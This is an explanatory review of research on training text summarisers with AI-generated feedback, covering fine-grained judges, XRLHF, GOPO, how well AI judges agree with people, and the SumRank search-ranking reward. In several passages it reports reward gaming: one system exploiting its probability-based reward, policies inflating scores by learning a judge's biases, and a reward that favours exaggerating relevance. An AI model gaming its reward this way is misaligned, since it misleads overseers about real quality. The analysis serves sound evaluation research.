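Knowing only which of two summaries is better doesn't tell you whether the other was inaccurate, incomplete or wordy, so *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* tests whether more specific feedback trains a better summariser. Thirteen models summarised 14,000 documents, and Llama 3 models then scored about 125,000 of the summaries in four ways. The most detailed method follows *FineSurE* (2024), which defines faithfulness as neither distorting the source nor adding to it, completeness as including all the key facts, and conciseness as leaving out everything else. Each training pair combined a preferred summary with a high enough score and a rejected one that scored at least 20 percentage points lower, or one point lower where scores used a five-point scale. DPO then trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama on 92,000 pairs for each kind of feedback.

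The first column of figures in the table gives the summary-level correlation of the feedback with human scores. The other columns give automatic scores for the trained summariser.

| Feedback | Agreement with people | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Small judge, one overall score | 0.358 | 0.836 | 0.594 | 0.453 |
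| Large judge, one overall score | 0.470 | 0.878 | 0.595 | 0.514 |
| Large judge, a score for each quality | 0.589 | 0.889 | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| Large judge, sentence by sentence and fact by fact | 0.649 | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

Training on the small judge's feedback made the summariser less faithful than it was without training. Replacing one overall score with three separate ones improved agreement with people but not the trained summariser's average quality, and only the detailed feedback improved both.

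The makeup of the pairs may explain this. With three overall ratings, 81% of the rejected summaries came from older models such as BART. A modern Llama model already outperforms these, so it learns little from their rejected summaries. With the detailed feedback, only 31% came from older models, so most pairs exposed the policy to the faults of models similar to it. The automatic scores also favour the detailed feedback, because both measure the same qualities.

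AI judges assess some of these qualities better than others. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, two annotators checked a judge's verdicts on 741 facts. On completeness, the judge agreed with the annotators as well as they agreed with each other, but it agreed less well on conciseness and faithfulness. The judge had marked about 79% of facts as faithful, so the researchers balanced the sample. Otherwise, an annotator who called every fact faithful would have agreed with the judge about 79% of the time.

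How well an AI judge agrees with people also depends on the language. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports that FineSurE's agreement with people on the faithfulness of news summaries was 0.72 in English but only 0.39 in Chinese. Even the Chinese result is better than ROUGE-L, whose correlations with human faithfulness scores ranged from −0.37 to 0.18 across languages and types of document.

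### Reddit posts as a test bed

TL;DR has become a standard test for training methods that aren't specific to summarisation, because its posts and comparisons are public and AI judges are cheap. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), an alternative to PPO, uses it with an AI judge. *SAW* (2026), a method for balancing several rewards, uses it with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. SAW's instructions reserve the highest marks for summaries that capture the main points of the reference, which a Reddit user wrote, so a summary can lose marks for covering different points from the ones that user chose.

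XRLHF is a method for repairing a policy after reinforcement learning. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a trained policy summarise 500 posts and used a public reward model, DeBERTa, to identify the bad summaries. For each one, they looked for the human comparisons most responsible for the high reward it received from the policy's own reward model. XRLHF represents each comparison as that model's vector for the preferred summary minus its vector for the rejected one, and finds the nearest comparisons whose weighted average reproduces the bad summary's vector. It then reverses the model's training on those comparisons and retrains the policy on the posts it had summarised badly, with a KL penalty to preserve its other summaries.

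The table shows how often the policy beat a supervised model before and after the repair, according to two judges. ReMax is another policy-gradient algorithm.

| Policy | DeBERTa (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, PPO | 65.8 → 76.8 | 70.4 → 79.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B, ReMax | 62.7 → 75.6 | 71.2 → 80.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 63.6 → 75.2 | 68.4 → 72.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, ReMax | 69.6 → 77.4 | 67.9 → 78.1 |

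The DeBERTa column is circular because the same model chose which summaries to repair and then judged the repairs, so the policy could improve its score by learning DeBERTa's preferences. DeBERTa was also trained on the TL;DR comparisons used for the policy's reward model, and may share that model's mistakes. GPT-4, which did not choose the summaries to repair, gave smaller gains in three of the four rows, averaging about 8 points against DeBERTa's 11. For Llama with PPO, the gain was only a third as large under GPT-4. Most of the improvement therefore remains when GPT-4 is the judge, but whether readers would notice it depends on how closely GPT-4's judgements match theirs.

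Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, changed how GRPO uses rewards. A reward model trained on comparisons learns which summary is better more reliably than by how much, so GOPO keeps only the ranking. In a group of $G$ summaries, the one ranked $\rho$ gets the advantage

$$A = 2 - \frac{4(\rho - 1)}{G - 1}.$$

Suppose four summaries have rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.90. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.64, −0.58, −0.52 and 1.73, so it reinforces only the last. GOPO gives them −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, so it also reinforces the third. GOPO prevents one inflated score from dominating the group, but it turns a reward difference of 0.01, which may be noise, into a sizeable difference in advantage.

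Skywork, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, provided the reward, and GPT-5 compared the results. On TL;DR, GPT-5 preferred the eight-billion-parameter GOPO policy to a GRPO policy at the same training step 52% to 61% of the time. For a four-billion-parameter policy, the advantage had nearly disappeared by the end of training (49% to 54%). Choi and colleagues note that GOPO's larger updates move the policy away from its starting model faster. Some of GOPO's lead at a given step may therefore come from having been optimised further.

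GPT-5 chose a winner on each of five criteria, and the summary that won most of them won overall. One criterion was complexity, including sophisticated vocabulary and sentence structure, which is an odd quality to reward in a summary of a Reddit post. Another was verbosity, but a padded summary could lose on that and still win on the other four.

A separate judge does not by itself remove the circularity. If it shares the reward model's bias towards longer or more elaborate summaries, training will raise both scores whether or not the summaries are better for readers.

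### How well AI judges agree with people

Researchers usually defend using an AI judge by citing a measurement of its agreement with people. Liu, Xu and colleagues cite Rafailov and colleagues, who checked this agreement by comparing three sets of summaries with those of their best PPO policy. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each set won. "Random PPO" is the same PPO policy, but it chooses words much more randomly.

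| Judge | DPO | Supervised | Random PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-4, asked which summary is better | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| GPT-4, also asked which is more concise | 54 | 32 | 12 |

When asked the simpler question, GPT-4 favoured PPO over DPO, whereas human judges favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they added the request for concision and used that version for their main results. With both versions, GPT-4 gave PPO a larger advantage over the supervised model than human judges did.

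Measuring agreement on individual pairs would not have revealed the problem. When comparing DPO and PPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time with the simpler question and 67% with the other, while people agreed with one another 65% of the time. Despite the higher agreement, GPT-4 with the simpler question favoured PPO overall, whereas people favoured DPO, because most of its errors were in PPO's favour.

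The measured agreement also depends on who supplies the ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had open Qwen models score the 1,600 news summaries in *SummEval*, where the experts' and crowd workers' ratings were almost unrelated. The largest model, 64 times the size of the smallest, agreed with the experts far better than the smallest did, but its agreement with the crowd workers was no better. Its scores on the four qualities had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'.

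One crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the workers were not answering at random. But their ratings hardly depended on which system had written the summary, whereas the experts' ratings did depend on it. The expert figures are therefore more relevant for comparing summarisers. On those, the largest judge averaged 0.55, against 0.76 for a single expert compared with the other two. The experts discussed disputed cases, which probably raised their figure.

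Narayanan calculated these correlations over all the summaries together. Agreement on summaries of one article by the same policy, which matters more for training, could be much lower.

Averaging the human ratings can also make a judge look better, because the average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's and easier to match. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), a judge's coverage scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the average of three annotators, almost as high as the correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 between pairs of annotators. If the annotators' scores varied equally, the judge's correlation with a single annotator would be about 0.65.

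AI judges can also favor summaries that copy from the source, as Ziegler and colleagues found their labelers did. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, GPT-4.1 compared summaries of scientific papers and preferred an untrained model's to a supervised model's, apparently because the untrained model's summaries read more smoothly as a result of copying.

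An AI judge that isn't used in training can still detect some faults. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that condenses information about a user into a short profile. One version learned to exploit its reward, which was based on word probabilities, and the judge, OpenAI's o1 model, rated that version's profiles less accurate and less concise. Annotators checked o1's scores and the reasons it gave.

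### Rewards from a later task

If a summary has a specific purpose, the reward can measure how well it serves that purpose, without a separate judgement of its quality. *SumRank* (Feng, Liu and Dou, 2026) summarises web pages for a search engine. A language model can rank search results by relevance, but it cannot process a hundred full pages well or quickly. SumRank gives it a short summary of each page, written for the user's query.

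The reward is NDCG@10, a standard measure of how well the first ten search results are ranked. It divides the relevance of the result at each position $i$ by $\log_2(i+1)$, adds up these values, and divides the sum by the highest sum possible. If only one result is relevant, the score is 1 when that result comes first and 0.5 when it comes third.

For each training query, SumRank starts with summaries of ten pages. The policy writes eight new summaries of one page, and each replaces the old one while the other nine stay fixed. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model ranks the ten pages after each replacement, and GRPO reinforces the summaries that led to the best ranking. If the page is irrelevant to the query, the policy gets the maximum reward of 1 for writing that it found no relevant information. Any other summary of that page gets the ranking score minus 0.25.

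| What the ranking model reads | Web search | Other searches |
|---|---|---|
| First 128 tokens of each page | 55.2 | 53.4 |
| Summaries by an untrained 3B model | 50.0 | 54.3 |
| Summaries by SumRank, 3B | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Summaries by SumRank, 7B | 57.3 | 59.0 |

The scores are NDCG@10 multiplied by 100, averaged over five datasets in each column. Without the reinforcement learning stage, the smaller SumRank model scored 54.9 on web search, slightly less than using the start of each page. Web pages, like news articles, tend to put the important information first. SumRank's lead was larger on the other searches. These include biomedical papers, where Feng and colleagues say the evidence is often deeper in the text.

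This reward is less circular than an AI judge's opinion, because the relevance labels come from the datasets rather than the ranking model. The tests also used a different, smaller ranking model than training did. However, the reward doesn't measure whether a summary is true, so a summary that exaggerates how well a relevant page answers the query gets a higher reward if it moves the page up the list.

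The summaries are also useful only to the ranking model. On web search, about 89% of the smaller model's outputs were statements that the page contained no relevant information. This helps rank a hundred pages, but it doesn't tell a reader what any one of those pages is about.
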